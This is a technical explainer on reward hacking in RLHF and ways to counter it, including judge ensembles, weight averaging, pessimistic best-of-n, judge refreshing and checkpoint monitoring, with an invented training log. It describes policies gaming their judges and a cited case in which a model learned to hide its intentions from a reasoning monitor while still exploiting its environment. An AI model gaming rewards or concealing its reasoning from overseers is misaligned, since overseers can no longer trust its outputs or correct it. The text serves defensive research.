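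Using judges from different pretraining runs helped. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger judge preferred the output to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single judge, 87.3% with five judges from one pretraining run, and 90% with five from different runs. Even so, policies trained against the most varied ensembles learned tricks that every member rewarded. About half of an assistant's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles help with borderline outputs, where the judges' scores differ, but not with outputs far from the training data, where the judges make the same mistakes.

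The 2026 theory supports both findings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if the judges' errors are unbiased, a policy trained on their average approaches the one a perfect judge would produce as the number of judges grows. If the judges share errors, the reward hacking persists. Under the earlier formula for independent noise, with an error standard deviation of 0.10 and β = 0.1, training raises one judge's average error by 0.10. Averaging five independent judges reduces that rise to 0.02. If half the error variance is common to all five, the rise is 0.06, and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.05.

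A team that wants an ensemble for tables should therefore choose judges of different origins, such as a vision-language model and a judge that reads only markup. It must also put their scores on a common scale before taking a minimum, because Bradley-Terry training allows each judge's scores to be shifted by an arbitrary constant for each input. Otherwise, the lowest score may reflect those constants rather than the quality of the table.

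Running several judges also takes more memory and computing power. To reduce both, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) estimates the uncertainty from the last layer of a single judge.

### One judge with averaged weights

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) avoid the extra computation of running several judges by merging them into one. They fine-tune several copies of one pretrained model on the same preferences, with different learning rates, dropout rates and data orders, then average each parameter across the copies. The merged judge is no slower than any of the originals.

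A policy trained against the averaged judge beat one trained against an ordinary judge 79.4% of the time, according to Ramé and colleagues' automated measure of preference. They also argue that the averaged judge memorises fewer wrong labels than an ensemble, because each copy memorises them differently. Increasing the number of copies from two to six and then ten improved quality and delayed but did not prevent its decline.

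Averaging weights works only if the copies share their pretraining, and in the ensemble experiments, judges with the same pretraining varied less than judges with different pretraining. The method reduces random errors and the effect of bad labels with little compute, but it is therefore unlikely to remove errors inherited from the base model.

### Pessimism in best-of-n

In best-of-n, drawing more outputs increases both the chance of finding a good one and the chance of finding one the judge badly overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate the two effects. Their method draws N outputs and uses the scores to calculate a threshold λ. It then accepts outputs at random, with probabilities proportional to the weight

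w = max(0, (r − λ)/β),

and returns the first one it accepts. The threshold makes the average weight equal to 1. This β sets the strength of a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which charges far more for making a rare output common. Turning a one-in-a-million output into the only output costs 13.8 nats of KL divergence, but about 500,000 units of chi-squared divergence.

The earlier string of repeated header tags appeared once in a million rollouts and scored 0.80. It made up essentially all outputs after training with a KL penalty at β = 0.005. The pessimistic weights at the same β give λ = 0.675 and a weight of 25 for the string, so it makes up only 25 outputs in a million.

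The pessimistic weights protect less against common mistakes. In the three-outcome example, where the judge scored plausible errors 0.02 above correct tables, the weights raise the share of these errors from 10% to 47% at β = 0.01 and to 100% at β = 0.002.

Huang and colleagues prove that the quality of their pessimistic method cannot fall below a fixed level however large N becomes, whereas best-of-n has no such floor. They tested both on school arithmetic with 8,192 answers per question. With the weakest of four judges, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. With the largest judge, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The method is therefore useful mainly as protection against a weak judge. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant, even though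 the comparison used the best β for each case.

### Refreshing the judge during the run

None of these methods corrects a mistake that the judges share. To correct one, the developer has to sample outputs from the current policy, label them, retrain the judge, and continue training the policy. The sample should include the highest-scoring outputs, because training will reinforce them, and some ordinary outputs, so that the judge stays accurate on those too.

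Ramé and colleagues name the continual need for annotation and computing power as the main drawback, but give no figure. If someone needs three seconds to check a table cell, a table of 40 cells takes two minutes, and labelling 2,000 tables for one refresh takes roughly 67 hours. A judge that already works fairly well may need fewer labels. For pictures generated from known markup, a program can label the new outputs with almost no effort, which is a strong reason to include such pictures in the training set.

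*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates the reward model during the run without new labels. It gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy's last layer computes for each token. An added attention layer combines these numbers with the reward model's own representation of the response, and their influence grows over the run. After each policy update, the method treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt as a new preference pair. It trains only the attention layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs, which takes little extra time or memory. A second training term spreads out the scores of responses to the same prompt.

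The table gives win rates for policies trained with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group:

| Policy and task | Fixed judge | Judge's scoring layer updated | Judge updated with hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, dialogue | 26.0% | 27.0% | 31.2% |
| LLaMA3-8B, dialogue | 30.2% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B, summaries | 75.3% | 66.9% | 81.6% |

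The judge's accuracy on held-out preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the LLaMA one. When Huang and colleagues replaced the hidden states with random noise, the LLaMA policy's win rate fell to 26.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information. However, updating the scoring layer on the judge's own rankings (the middle column) helped slightly with dialogue but lowered results on summaries by more than eight points.

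The full method also uses the judge's own rankings. If the judge scores a table with a wrong digit highest in its group, the update treats that table as preferred. The policy's hidden states might indicate uncertainty about the digit, but the training doesn't require the judge to use that information. The experiments also measure quality at the end of fixed-length runs, so they show that the judge is better but not how much longer one could safely train against it.

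In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a judge and a policy that adapt only to each other can settle on the same shortcuts. In one system they describe, self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable judge without human preference data. Another approach trains the judge to resist the policy's current outputs and doesn't need new human labels at each step. With any of these methods, the developer still needs a measure from outside the training loop.

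### What to record at each checkpoint

That outside measure needs to stay out of the reward, because the policy would otherwise optimise it too. Wang and colleagues describe coding experiments in which a monitor that read the model's written reasoning was good at catching reward hacking. Once training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept exploiting the environment.

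The measure should also come from a different source than the judge. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger judge trained on the same preferences, and again with a general language model that was not trained on them. The general model's scores showed declines that the larger judge's scores did not. For tables, a program can compute the share of cells with the right text under the right headers, which is a better measure than either model's score.

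The thresholds below are reasonable starting points, though no one has tested them as a set:

| What to record | Pattern that calls for a stop |
|---|---|
| Cell accuracy on 1,000 held-out pictures | It falls by more than twice its standard error while the judge's score rises |
| Number of outputs with each type of failure | One type grows by more than twice the standard error of the change since the last checkpoint, while any rise in fully correct outputs is within the noise |
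| Length, number of rows, empty cells and tags per cell | The averages move outside the range of the reference tables, or keep changing after cell accuracy has stopped improving |
| People's blind review of the highest-scoring outputs | They find more errors than at an earlier checkpoint, or an error that no category covers |

Counting each type of failure matters because training can increase both successes and one type of failure, as it did in the drawer experiments. The developer should inspect those failures while correct outputs are still clearly increasing, and stop training once they no longer are. Length and format are easy to measure and would have revealed the lists and the doubled length of the summaries in the ensemble experiments, but missing numbers must be counted separately. A change in length alone is weak evidence, since a policy that stops omitting rows will also write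 longer tables.

For the blind review, the developer mixes the highest-scoring outputs from the current checkpoint with those from an earlier one, using the same pictures for both. Reviewers see each output beside its picture without knowing its score or checkpoint. Fifty outputs from each checkpoint are enough to detect a rise in faulty tables from 10% to 30%, but not a rise from 10% to 15%. Reviewers also describe any fault they notice in their own words, because the blind review is the only one of the four checks that can reveal a failure nobody has thought to count.

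The corruption tests are also worth repeating during the run. Wang and colleagues describe a method that alters the policy's outputs during training and compares how much the judge's score changes when the formatting is altered and when the content is damaged. For tables, a program can change one digit in each correct output from each checkpoint. If the judge penalises this change less as training continues, its score has become less informative about the figures.

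The survey also describes a sharp drop in the size of the numbers in the policy's final layer, which seems to accompany answers that ignore the input. Logging their size takes little compute, but a developer would need earlier runs to know how large a drop is normal.

### An invented log for the table model

The numbers below are invented. Every 100 steps, the developer has the policy transcribe the same 1,000 held-out pictures, whose markup is known. "Tidy but wrong" means the table renders and has the right structure but contains at least one wrong number.

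| Step | KL (nats) | Judge score | Cell accuracy | Fully correct | Tidy but wrong | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 76.0% | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.63 | 83.0% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 200 | 4 | 0.71 | 87.9% | 56% | 26% | 18% |
| 300 | 9 | 0.77 | 87.5% | 58% | 34% | 8% |
| 400 | 16 | 0.81 | 83.3% | 59% | 38% | 3% |

The developer should stop at step 300 and go back to the policy from step 200. Between those steps, tidy tables with wrong figures rose from 260 to 340, an increase of almost four standard errors, while the two-point rise in fully correct tables is within the noise. Tidy tables with wrong figures also became more common at steps 100 and 200, but fully correct tables were then still clearly increasing, by 10 and 6 points. Cell accuracy alone would not yet justify stopping, because it has fallen by only 0.4 points, with a standard error of about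 0.8.

The log includes step 400 to show what would have happened next. Cell accuracy falls by another 4.2 points because the tidy tables contain more errors. On average, 88% of the cells in a tidy table are correct at step 200, 75% at step 300 and 60% at step 400. The policy has learned to fill difficult cells with plausible numbers, which the judge accepts.

The share of fully correct tables rises at every checkpoint, so anyone who watched only the success rate would have continued training. The share rises because some broken tables become correct. But between steps 200 and 400, correct tables gain 3 percentage points while tidy tables with wrong figures gain 12. Wrong figures are more dangerous than broken tables, because a user will notice a table that doesn't render but may copy a wrong figure into a report.

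A KL budget of 10 nats would not have stopped the run by step 300. Before continuing from step 200, the developer should label the tidy tables from step 300 that the judge scored highest, retrain the judge with them added to its training data, and test it on other pictures. The new judge may score on a different scale, so the developer should also use it to rescore the saved outputs from steps 0 to 200 before comparing them with later outputs.
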